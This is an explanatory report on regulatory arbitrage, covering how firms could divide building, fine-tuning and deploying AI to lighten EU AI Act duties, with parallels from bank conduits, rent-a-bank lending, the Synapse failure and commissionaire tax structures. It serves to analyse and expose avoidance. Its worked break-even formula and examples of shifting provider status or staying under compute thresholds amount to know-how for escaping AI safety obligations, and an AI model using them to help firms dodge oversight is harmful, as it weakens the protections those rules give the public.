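# Regulatory arbitrage through the structure of who builds and who deploys AI

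## What regulatory arbitrage is and how AI laws divide duties between firms

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity to get lighter legal treatment without much changing its economic substance. Banks have done this with loans, and multinationals have done it with profits. AI laws also create opportunities for it, because they place different duties on the firm that builds a model, the firm that modifies it and the firm that uses it. A company can sometimes lower its legal burden by changing which firm does which job, even though the same software does the same work for the same people.

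A common starting point is Victor Fleischer's article "Regulatory Arbitrage". Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties who exploit a gap between "the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" by restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs without changing the underlying economics too much. The last condition matters most. A company that drops a risky product because a rule has made it expensive has probably done what regulators hoped for, while one that hands the same product to an affiliate and carries on has changed only the paperwork. Fleischer also argues that arbitrage shifts the cost of regulation onto other people and makes it harder to see who is accountable.

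Lawyers distinguish lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the legal theorist Leo Katz's term "avoision" for conduct that falls between the two. The paper counts conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent and leaves the firm better off than plain compliance would. One of its examples is a 2001 Chrysler that the company designed to qualify as a light truck, a category with looser environmental requirements than passenger cars.

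It can be hard to tell whether a firm is defeating the intent of a law. The declared aims of the EU's AI Act, the law at the centre of most of these questions, are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to promote innovation. A firm that trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold may be undermining the Act, or it may be using room that the drafters left on purpose. Yew and colleagues also concede that courts had not yet interpreted the Act when they wrote, so some of the manoeuvres they list may not work.

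In the familiar, geographical form of regulatory arbitrage, a firm moves its headquarters, servers or profits to a country with lighter rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024) study this form in *AI Regulation*. They argue that governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to further national interests, and that companies act strategically within that contest, sometimes by trying to capture the rule-making itself. The result is a trade-off between arbitrage and the fragmentation of rules across countries. They think countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but that national rivalry will hinder this.

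The EU tried in advance to stop firms from avoiding its AI rules by relocating. The AI Act applies to a provider outside the Union if it sells in the Union or if people there use its system's output. Some gaps remain. Yew and colleagues point out, for instance, that it is still unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. But a firm that wants European customers cannot shed most of its duties by relocating. Two firms can, however, change the duties each has by dividing the work between them differently, without moving or giving up those customers.

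### The chain from training to use

Several organisations are often involved in making and using an AI product. One firm trains a model on a very large body of general data. The same firm or another modifies it, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Someone then builds the model into a product, and an organisation such as an employer, hospital or bank uses it. One company can do all of this, or four companies can divide the work.

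The AI Act attaches roles to these stages, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) examines the definitions closely. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service under that name or trademark is enough. The definition applies whether the system or model is supplied for payment or free of charge. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity.

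The firm that trains and releases a model is normally the provider of the model, the firm that builds a product with it is the provider of the system, and the hospital or bank that uses the product is the deployer. A firm that only fine-tunes a model has no separate role. Under the European Commission's guidance, it may become the provider of a new model or stay outside the model rules, depending on how much computing it used relative to the original training.

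The Act places most of the burden on providers, whose duties Fabiano finds in over 80 of its articles. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or school admissions, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, vet training data, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. A deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and keep the logs it controls, but it can become the provider if it substantially changes a high-risk system.

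For models, the duties depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set 10^23 operations as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, if the model can also generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, give information to the firms that build on it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, its term for the dangers of the most capable models. The provider must then also notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and secure the model against attack.

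### The timetable and the fines

In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of this because technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. The calendar is now as follows.

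| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment and education |
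| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Firms can therefore benefit from releasing a system early, regardless of who builds it and who deploys it.

The Act's fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Yew and colleagues cite that figure to explain why firms would follow the letter of the Act while working around it. A firm whose role is in dispute would more likely face the lower tier of up to €15 million or 3%, which covers most provider and deployer duties and the rules for general-purpose models. For small companies and, since July, somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum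 is the lower of the two amounts.

### When restructuring pays

The incentive fits into one line. Let C be the compliance cost that a new structure saves, R the cost of restructuring, p the probability that an authority looks through the structure and reclassifies the firm, and L the loss if it does. Restructuring pays when

C > R + p × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a software company sells a tool for screening job applicants. Complying as the tool's provider would cost it €1.5 million over three years. Instead, it arranges for a small recruitment agency to market the tool under the agency's name. The agency can use simplified paperwork and would comply for €500,000, which it deducts from the price it pays the company. The company therefore saves €1 million (C). Legal fees and a lower margin cost it €300,000 (R). If an authority decides that the company was the provider all along,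 late compliance, a fine and lost sales would cost it €4 million (L). At a 10% chance of that, R plus the expected loss is €700,000, so the company gains €300,000. At a 20% chance, the total is €1.1 million, and the company would do better to comply. The break-even probability is (C − R) / L, or 17.5%.

In this example, C is the combined saving to the two firms. If the agency had to spend the full €1.5 million, it would charge for it, and there would be no gain. Arbitrage therefore requires a duty that shrinks or disappears when it passes from one firm to the other. L depends heavily on what authorities do after they reclassify someone. If they only order the company to comply and don't fine it, L might be €1.5 million, and the break-even probability rises to about 47%.

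The calculation changes again for very large companies, because the maximum fine grows with turnover while the cost of documenting one system does not. Such a company is unlikely to take the risk just to save on paperwork. It might do so to avoid delaying a launch or disclosing a model's details to a regulator. The effects of delay and disclosure also belong in C, though they are much harder to estimate.

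Fleischer's list of what limits arbitrage fits into the same line. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), in which the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks why there is not more arbitrage, gives the list as legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, together with transaction costs. Transaction costs are part of R, legal constraints raise p, and a political backlash can raise L well beyond any fine.

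Competition does not remove the incentive either. In financial markets, traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive push the two prices together. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that this does not happen when the price difference comes from regulation, and that the regulatory cost keeps two otherwise equivalent transactions at different prices. Such an opportunity can last until someone changes the rule or its enforcement.

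### How large the savings might be

Yew and colleagues repeat two widely circulated figures for the cost of complying with the AI Act: up to €400,000, and up to 17% of development costs. Both trace back to a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners did for the Commission in late 2020, before the Commission published its proposal. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, drew on that study in 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller announced the center's result that a small or mid-sized business with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

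CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), an objection from the researchers behind the original numbers, says their study put a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that the €400,000 was probably the sum of the two upper figures. A firm that already has such a system would not pay the full amount, and a firm that sets one up can reuse it for its next product. The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be about a tenth of all AI systems, and only to companies that meet none of the requirements in their normal business. Mueller stood by the inclusion of quality management. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left it out of their own assessment because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system.

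There is little newer evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reuses the first impact assessment's estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers of high-risk systems together, plus about €100 million for verification. It adds 34% if no standards are ready, a figure that comes from a survey of companies' expectations.

On these numbers, the saving on a single high-risk system would often be too small to pay for a reorganisation, unless the system was expensive to develop. The numbers don't cover general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no duties for them. Any estimate of C is therefore close to guesswork for the strongest models, where the temptation to restructure matters most for safety.

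### Four ways to divide the work

Contracting out development is the obvious method of arbitrage, but it is a weak one under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has a system developed, so a bank that commissions a credit-scoring system and puts its own name on it is the provider, even if it wrote none of the code. Fabiano concludes that this wording prevents arbitrage through outsourcing, which is true as long as the bank's name stays on the system. If the contractor markets the system under its own name instead, as the agency did in the invented example, the contractor becomes the provider.

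A company can also avoid a duty by setting up a subsidiary. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, imagine a law that forbids only the main developer to train on certain datasets. The developer could found a separate company to fine-tune the model on those data. They suggest assigning responsibility to whoever holds "economic authority" over development or deployment, rather than to the legal person that acts. The July 2026 amendments contain parts of that idea. Small firms may run a simplified quality management system only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, so a large group cannot use a small subsidiary to qualify. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose model comes from the same provider or from another company in the same undertaking (the EU term for companies that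 the law treats as one business). If an independent firm builds the system, national authorities generally still supervise it.

In a third arrangement, a firm builds on another firm's open-weight model, one whose trained parameters others can download and run. The upstream developer, which trained the model, has already paid for the training and taken on any duties that came with it. The downstream firm gets the model's capabilities without crossing a compute threshold itself. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream changes can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards. They add that many of the controls a regulator might demand of the upstream developer would be impractical for open models.

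In the last arrangement, the developer keeps the model in-house, so there is no second firm. Most provider duties begin when a system or model is placed on the market, meaning it is first made available in the EU. A model that only the developer's own staff use may never be placed on the market. The Act also exempts systems and models that firms develop and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues note that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, and that the results can later end up in products.

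### Telling arbitrage from ordinary business

All four arrangements also exist for reasons unrelated to regulation, and one would expect a split between builder and fine-tuner even without AI laws. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which rules out in-house training for most organisations. But those organisations hold confidential data that model developers cannot get. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell AI assistants to lawyers, fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. For one such product, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. Williams and colleagues add that the firms that build large models are unlikely to have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt them to every use.

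The structure alone therefore proves very little. A better test, based on Fleischer's definition, is whether the arrangement would still make sense if the law treated both versions alike. Signs that it would not include a reorganisation shortly before a duty takes effect, or a cluster of models just under a compute threshold. Another sign is that the engineers, servers and decision-makers stay the same while a contract sends the profits and losses back to where they were before. A structure that costs more to run than the old one, with no gain except a lighter legal category, is stronger evidence still.

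In the abstract of his article in volume 107 of the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Partnoy argues that scholars should stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and look at what the decision-makers intended, and whether they reasonably believed that the transaction deserved its favourable treatment. Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of both, but outsiders rarely see them before a lawsuit or an investigation. For the AI Act, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of any kind in 2025, and they relied on precedents from older areas of law to argue that it would come.

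## Finance: off-balance-sheet conduits and rented bank charters

Banks have practised this kind of regulatory arbitrage for longer than AI companies have, and their record is better documented because banks publish accounts and rating agencies report on the vehicles banks set up. Two structures from the past 25 years resemble the AI cases. In one, a bank created a separate company to hold loans and backed that company's debts. In the other, a bank and an unrelated firm divide a lending business by contract, and the firm benefits from the bank's legal privileges.

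### How a conduit worked

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is roughly the money its shareholders have put in or left in. Capital absorbs losses, and regulators set a minimum because a failing bank harms other banks and the wider economy, while its owners don't pay for most of that harm. Before 2008 the basic requirement was about 8% of a bank's assets, with safer assets counted at less than full value. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so each extra dollar of required capital makes a loan more expensive to hold.

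An asset-backed commercial paper conduit let a bank stay in the lending business with much less capital:

1. The bank, as sponsor, set up a company whose only purpose was to hold financial assets.
2. This company, the conduit, bought loans and securities that would mature in three to five years. Some came from the bank itself, others from its customers or from other institutions. Most had the top credit rating or were of similar quality.
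3. The conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU, usually for 30 days or less. Money market funds were the main buyers.
4. When the paper matured, the conduit sold new paper and used the proceeds to repay the old.
5. The bank promised to pay off the maturing paper at face value if the conduit could not sell any more. In return, it took a fee or kept the conduit's remaining profit.

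The bank's promise made the paper safe enough for money market funds. It also left the risk of the loans with the bank, although another company formally owned them. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) used Moody's reports to collect data on nearly every conduit from 2001 to 2009. They counted 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of paper outstanding at the start of 2007, and commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it.

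### Why the guarantees needed so little capital

US regulators distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank had kept the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators thought this covered a temporary shortage of buyers, not bad loans, and they required no capital for it until 2004.

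Banks then wrote the definition of default so that the difference almost disappeared. Assets typically counted as in default once their rating fell below investment grade or late payments passed a set level. Both measures change slowly, while the median maturity of outstanding paper was 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could therefore stop buying and collect from the bank long before the assets met that definition. Moody's openly described the benefit in a 2003 guide, explaining that a sponsor could finance its customers without holding additional regulatory capital.

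The table applies the old US rules to $1 billion of ordinary corporate loans. It also shows what happened to each kind of paper in the crisis, using figures from Acharya and colleagues.

| Guarantee | Promise to investors | Capital before July 2004 | Share of paper in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Bank repays regardless of the assets | $80 million | 0% |
| Liquidity | Bank repays unless the assets are in default | None | 0% |
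| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit may delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | None | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also issues longer-term debt without a guarantee | None | 16.6% |

From July 2004, regulators required banks to hold a tenth of the normal capital against liquidity guarantees, or $8 million in this example. If the loans then lost 5% of their value, the bank would have to absorb a $50 million loss with $8 million of capital.

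The same example shows why banks used conduits. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders require an annual return 5 percentage points higher than short-term lenders do. On $80 million of capital, that adds $4 million a year in costs, or 0.4% of the loans. The few banks that published their conduit revenue earned about 0.1%, or $1 million in this example, so a fully capitalised conduit would have lost $3 million a year. With $8 million of capital, the extra cost falls to $400,000 and the conduit earns a $600,000 profit. The revenue figure rests mainly on Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, so the exact profit is uncertain, but revenue would have had to be four times as high for a fully capitalised conduit to break even. Conduits therefore clearly fail the introduction's test for telling arbitrage from ordinary business.

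### How banks kept the exemption

Regulators had a chance to end this after Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in 2001. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, reviewed the treatment of conduits and in 2003 told banks to bring them onto their balance sheets. The market stopped growing while the outcome was in doubt. In July 2004, four federal bank regulators permanently excluded these assets from the main capital calculation, even where the accounting rules put them on the balance sheet, leaving only the 10% charge for liquidity guarantees.

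US banks also had to satisfy a cruder test, which compared capital with total assets regardless of risk. To meet it, they had to keep conduits off the balance sheet, and the accounting rule allowed this if someone else took on the conduit's expected loss. That loss was tiny because high-quality assets had rarely defaulted. Banks passed it to outside investors by selling them "expected loss notes", which by one estimate amounted to 0.1% of a conduit's assets. If an investor put $1 million at risk on $1 billion of loans, the bank could leave the other $999 million off its balance sheet, even though it would bear nearly all of any serious loss. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

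Growth resumed at once, and paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. By contrast, regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for a bank's own loans, and Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits.

Two countries are a small sample, so Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. A one-standard-deviation increase in that ratio was associated with a fall in conduit exposure of about 40% of the average. They found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which did not lower capital requirements. This supports the regulatory explanation, though large banks used credit guarantees so little that a relationship would have been hard to detect. Use of liquidity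 guarantees was only weakly related to the official capital ratio. The researchers had expected this because the conduits themselves kept the official ratio healthy, which also meant that a supervisor who watched only that ratio would have missed the build-up in conduit exposure.

### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the US central bank's benchmark rate. Many investors stopped buying the paper, and the market shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The banks had to honour their guarantees.

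Outside investors lost very little. No commercial paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper did. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. These totals are rough, because conduits did not publish their losses and the researchers had to assume that the assets lost 5% to 15%. The split of losses between sponsors and investors is more certain, because it follows from who was repaid.

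To hold the normal 8%, the 30 largest sponsors would have needed another $69 billion of capital, about 6% of their core capital. But Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, would have needed extra capital equal to 80% of its core capital. It could not meet its guarantees and on 17 August became the first bank to need a bailout. Acharya and colleagues accept that an 8% requirement would not have covered every loss, but argue that it would probably have stopped banks from setting up the conduits.

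The inequality in the introduction leaves out this kind of loss. No authority reclassified Sachsen Landesbank's conduits. The structure failed because the bank still bore the risk and had no capital to cover it. A firm that weighs only the legal risk can therefore favor a structure that endangers the firm as well as everyone else.

### The reforms after 2008

In June 2009 the Financial Accounting Standards Board dropped the arithmetic test that had made expected loss notes useful. Since 2010 a company has had to consolidate a vehicle if it can direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. A sponsor that picks the assets and guarantees the commercial paper meets both conditions, even if someone else holds the expected loss notes.

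The capital rules followed in January 2010, when US bank regulators withdrew the 2004 exclusion and gave banks a short transition period. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, had already raised the standard conversion rate for short-term liquidity guarantees to such vehicles from 20% to 50%. It later added a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure, including off-balance-sheet commitments. The market has stayed far below its 2007 size, although the crisis would have scared off many investors even without reform.

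Off-balance-sheet vehicles also exposed banks to risks beyond their contractual obligations. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet to protect their creditors, though it had no legal duty to do so. In its 2017 guidelines on this "step-in risk", the Basel Committee asked banks to identify such cases themselves and set no automatic capital charge.

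The reforms treat a sponsor and its vehicle as one business when the sponsor controls the vehicle. Later group-wide tax rules and the supervision of AI firms in one group use the same approach. It does not obviously apply when the two firms have different owners and each does a real part of the work.

### Renting a bank's charter

Many US states limit the interest on consumer loans. A nonbank lender usually needs a licence in each state where it lends, and must obey that state's limit. But a 1980 federal law lets a state-chartered bank charge the rate that its home state allows, even to borrowers in a state with a lower limit, as the Congressional Research Service's *En Banc Tenth Circuit to Consider Scope of DIDMCA Opt-Out Provision* (2026) explains. Federally chartered national banks already had this power, which lawyers call exporting the interest rate.

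A non-bank can use the privilege by partnering with a bank in a state with a high limit or none. The non-bank designs the loan, advertises it and runs the website and the scoring model. The bank approves the lending criteria, is named in the contract as the lender and pays out the money. A few days later it sells the loan, or the right to most of the repayments, to the non-bank or to investors. The non-bank deals with the borrower from then on, and the bank keeps a fee or a small share. Critics call this "rent-a-bank" lending, while the industry calls it a bank partnership.

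Suppose a state caps interest at 36% and a borrower there takes out a $3,000 loan, repaying it all after a year. A licensed non-bank could charge at most $1,080 in interest. If a partner bank from another state instead makes the loan at 120% and sells 95% of it to the non-bank, the interest is $3,600, of which the non-bank collects $3,420 and the bank $180. The non-bank uses the same software and staff to serve the same customer, but collects $2,340 more in interest because the bank's name is on the contract. The 120% rate is hypothetical but not extreme for this kind of lending.

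### The true lender test

Courts and state regulators have responded with the "true lender" test, under which they determine which firm is really making the loan, whatever the contract says. They usually look for the firm with the "predominant economic interest", based on whose money is at risk and who gets most of the profit.

West Virginia's highest court upheld this approach in 2014 in a case against CashCall, a Californian company that marketed loans in the name of a small South Dakota bank. CashCall had agreed to buy the loans within days and to cover the bank's losses from the programme. The bank had almost nothing at stake, so the court treated CashCall as the lender and applied state law to it. Other courts have looked only at which party the contract names as the lender, and it is harder to argue that a bank is the lender in name only when it keeps part of each loan. A national firm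 may therefore count as the lender in one state and as a service provider in another.

In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tried to settle the question for them with a rule. A bank counted as the lender if, on the date of origination, the contract named it as lender or it funded the loan. The OCC argued that legal uncertainty discouraged useful partnerships, and that a clear rule would leave the bank answerable for the loan. Opponents replied that any rent-a-bank scheme could meet the rule by naming the bank as lender in the contract, and this is hard to dispute. The rule would have cut p, the probability of reclassification in the inequality, to nearly zero for partners of national banks.

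The rule lasted six months before Congress repealed it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities cancel recent regulations. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in May 2021, the House voted 218 to 208 in June, and President Biden signed the repeal on 30 June. The OCC may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it.

Two other federal rules from 2020 survived, under which interest that was lawful when a bank made a loan stays lawful after the bank sells it. A non-bank that buys the loan can rely on these rules only if the bank really made the loan, so the outcome of many cases still depends on who the true lender was. Illinois and Maine wrote the true lender test into their statutes in 2021. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Moves to Opt Out of DIDMCA Preemption* lists similar bills in Missouri and New York.

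### Colorado's attempt to opt out

Colorado avoided arguing about each partnership by opting out of rate exporting in 2023, which the 1980 law lets a state do for loans "made in" that state. It announced that it would enforce its rate limits against banks chartered by other states that lend to Coloradans. Trade associations for banks and financial technology firms sued. American Banker's *Appeals court vacates Colorado 'rent-a-bank' ban on rates* notes that the case particularly affects partnerships with these firms, which often depend on state-chartered banks.

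The dispute is about where a loan is made. The associations argue that lenders make loans, so a loan is made where the bank is. A federal district court found this persuasive in 2024 and blocked Colorado from enforcing its limits against the associations' members. In November 2025 a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision two to one. The majority reasoned that a loan needs a borrower as well as a lender, so it is made in a state if either is there. The dissenting judge, Veronica Rossman, thought this defeated the purpose of the 1980 law, which was to let state banks compete with national banks on equal terms.

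The full court set the 2025 ruling aside on 2 April 2026 and agreed to rehear the case. According to the Congressional Research Service, this left the 2024 injunction in force. *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* (Berry, 2026) reports that judges were sceptical of Colorado's position at the hearing on 18 August. Questions at a hearing are an imperfect guide to a ruling, but Colorado now seems more likely to lose than it did after the 2025 decision.

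Oregon passed its own opt-out in April 2026, for consumer loans of up to $50,000. News From The States reports that the loans the bill's sponsors had in mind are mostly short-term and average $3,000. The statute also applies to anyone who acts as an agent, broker or facilitator for covered loans to Oregon residents, so a non-bank can't avoid it just by leaving its name off the contract. Trade groups sued in June and asked for an injunction in July. Orrick's *Trade groups move for preliminary injunction in Oregon DIDMCA opt-out challenge* (2026) reports that they cited briefs from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. The FDIC had sided with Colorado in 2024.

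Even a complete victory for the states would leave a gap, because they have no equivalent opt-out for national banks. A non-bank could get round the opt-out by ending its contract with a state-chartered bank in Utah and signing one with a national bank. Phil Goldfeder, who heads the American Fintech Council, one of the groups that sued Colorado, objects to the gap as unfair. In American Banker's *Oregon on the verge of closing interest rate 'loophole'*, he complains that the law "put handcuffs on community banks" while national banks carry on.

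### Do partnerships widen access to credit?

The best argument for these partnerships is that they reach people whom banks turn away. A small bank may have capital and a licence but no way to find customers across the country, while a technology firm may be able to find customers but lack capital and a licence. Together they can lend to people with thin credit histories. The American Fintech Council (2026) says that Colorado's opt-out would create a fragmented system and limit access to safe, affordable credit.

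That claim comes from an interested party, but independent evidence supports part of it. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held, in *Madden v. Midland Funding*, that a debt buyer could not rely on a national bank's exemption from state interest limits. The legal scholars Honigsberg, Jackson and Squire compared lending by online platforms in New York and Connecticut, where the ruling applied, with lending in other states. Loans to the riskiest borrowers fell sharply in the two states. So interest limits seem to reduce lending, and partnerships that avoid them seem to increase it.

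Whether the extra loans help borrowers is a separate question. Platforms of that kind generally charged no more than about 36%, so the study has little bearing on loans at 120% or 160%, where a borrower who falls behind can soon owe more in interest than the original loan. In *Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds that Federal Law Allows States to Opt to Enforce Their Interest Rate Limits*, the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, describes such lending as evasion by predatory lenders and urges more states to act. Colorado's 2020 settlement with two online lenders, Avant and Marlette, draws a sensible line between the two kinds of lending. It allowed the lenders and their partner banks to continue on conditions that included a 36% ceiling.

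### Regulation or better technology?

Non-banks have also taken over much of US mortgage lending, and economists have tried to measure how much of their growth comes from lighter regulation. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied lenders that make mortgages without taking deposits and so escape much of banking regulation. These lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled from 2007 to 2015.

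The researchers studied four changes that burdened banks more in some places than in others: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to service mortgages, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the closure of a federal supervisor whose banks moved to the OCC. Banks retreated most where these burdens rose most, and non-banks partly filled the gap. In the researchers' model of the mortgage market, regulation accounts for about 60% of non-banks' national growth and technology for about 30%.

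The split depends on the model. An earlier draft, summarised in Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, attributed up to 55% of the growth to regulation and 35% to technology. Regulation has the larger share in both versions, and the geographical evidence supports this without relying on the model. Technology matters too. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, which suggests that customers were paying for speed and convenience.

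Most of this growth probably happened because banks withdrew and competitors with fewer obligations took their customers, not because any one company deliberately restructured. The activity moved to lighter regulation without a sham contract or a captive subsidiary. Much of the risk still ended up with public institutions. Chicago Booth notes that the online lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Seru (2019), one of the four researchers, concludes that regulators should analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. A study of banks alone would have shown a safer banking system but missed the lending that had moved to shadow banks.

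### Synapse and the missing ledger

The failure of Synapse Financial Technologies in 2024 involved deposits rather than loans, but it came from the same kind of partnership. Synapse, a San Francisco start-up, connected consumer finance apps to banks. A customer saw a balance in an app such as Yotta, while the money was held with that of thousands of others in a pooled account at a partner bank, such as Evolve Bank & Trust in Arkansas. Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person, and over time it spread customers' money across several banks.

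Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, Evolve lost access to Synapse's systems and froze the accounts because it could not tell whom to pay. More than 100,000 people were cut off from about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, former FDIC chair Jelena McWilliams, compared the banks' holdings with Synapse's records and found a shortfall of between $65 million and $96 million. Synapse and the banks blamed each other. Deposit insurance did not cover the gap, because it pays out when a bank fails, and no bank had failed.

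Supervisors had noticed the general weakness. Examinations that began in 2023 led the Federal Reserve to order Evolve in June 2024 to improve its controls over such partnerships. But an examiner at one bank could check only that bank's pooled total. To see that customers' balances added up to more than all the banks held, someone would have had to combine every bank's records with Synapse's ledger, and Synapse was not a bank and had no bank supervisor of its own. The banks had a duty to keep depositors' money safe, but a contractor held the information they needed to do so.

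In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks keep records of each person's share of such pooled accounts and reconcile them daily. A bank could still have another firm keep the records, but only if the bank had direct and continuous access to them, including if that firm went bankrupt.

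## Tax: splitting sales from profits

A multinational can split a sale between two companies it owns, much as a bank partnership splits a loan between two independent firms. A customer in a high-tax country deals with local staff, while most of the profit goes to a sister company abroad. Governments have responded by examining individual arrangements to see which company does the work, and by setting a minimum tax for the group as a whole.

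### When a country can tax a foreign company

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a sufficient local presence. The OECD (2018), the organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts the model for these treaties, points out that the definition of permanent establishment therefore determines whether a foreign seller owes income tax there.

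Under the 1968 treaty between France and Ireland, which is typical, an Irish company has a permanent establishment in France if it does business through a fixed place there, such as an office. It also has one if someone who is not independent of it regularly uses powers in France to bind it commercially. An Irish company with neither can sell to French customers without owing French tax on the profit.

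Owning a French subsidiary does not change this by itself. France taxes the subsidiary as a separate company on its own profit, which depends on what the Irish company pays it.

### A commissionaire arrangement, step by step

In many European countries, a commissionaire is an agent who sells in its own name but on someone else's account. A group that already sells through a French distributor could use one as follows:

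1. The distributor stops buying goods from its Irish sister company and reselling them. It becomes a commissionaire.
2. The Irish company, called the principal, now owns the goods until they pass to the customer.
3. The French company finds customers, negotiates and signs contracts in its own name.
4. The sales revenue goes to the principal, which pays the French company a commission.
5. The customer has a contract with the French company only. Since that contract does not legally bind the principal, the principal argues that it has no agent with power to bind it, and so no permanent establishment.

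Suppose French customers spend €100 million a year on goods that cost €60 million to make, and the French company spends €10 million on staff and offices. The company buys the goods for €80 million if it is a distributor, or receives its costs plus 10% if it is a commissionaire. The table uses the main corporate tax rates from before 2015, which were 33.33% in France and 12.5% in Ireland.

| | Distributor | Commissionaire |
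|---|---|---|
| Sales to French customers | €100m | €100m |
| French company's margin or fee | €20m | €11m |
| Profit taxed in France | €10m | €1m |
| Profit taxed in Ireland | €20m | €29m |
| Total tax | €5.83m | €3.96m |

The group makes €30 million either way but saves almost €1.9 million a year in tax. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes groups that replaced their distributors in this way and moved profit out of a country without substantively changing the work done there. This is plainly arbitrage by the introduction's definition. The principal does now carry the risk of unsold stock, which a group could cite in its defence, but a company that can barely refuse its parent's terms never bore that risk independently.

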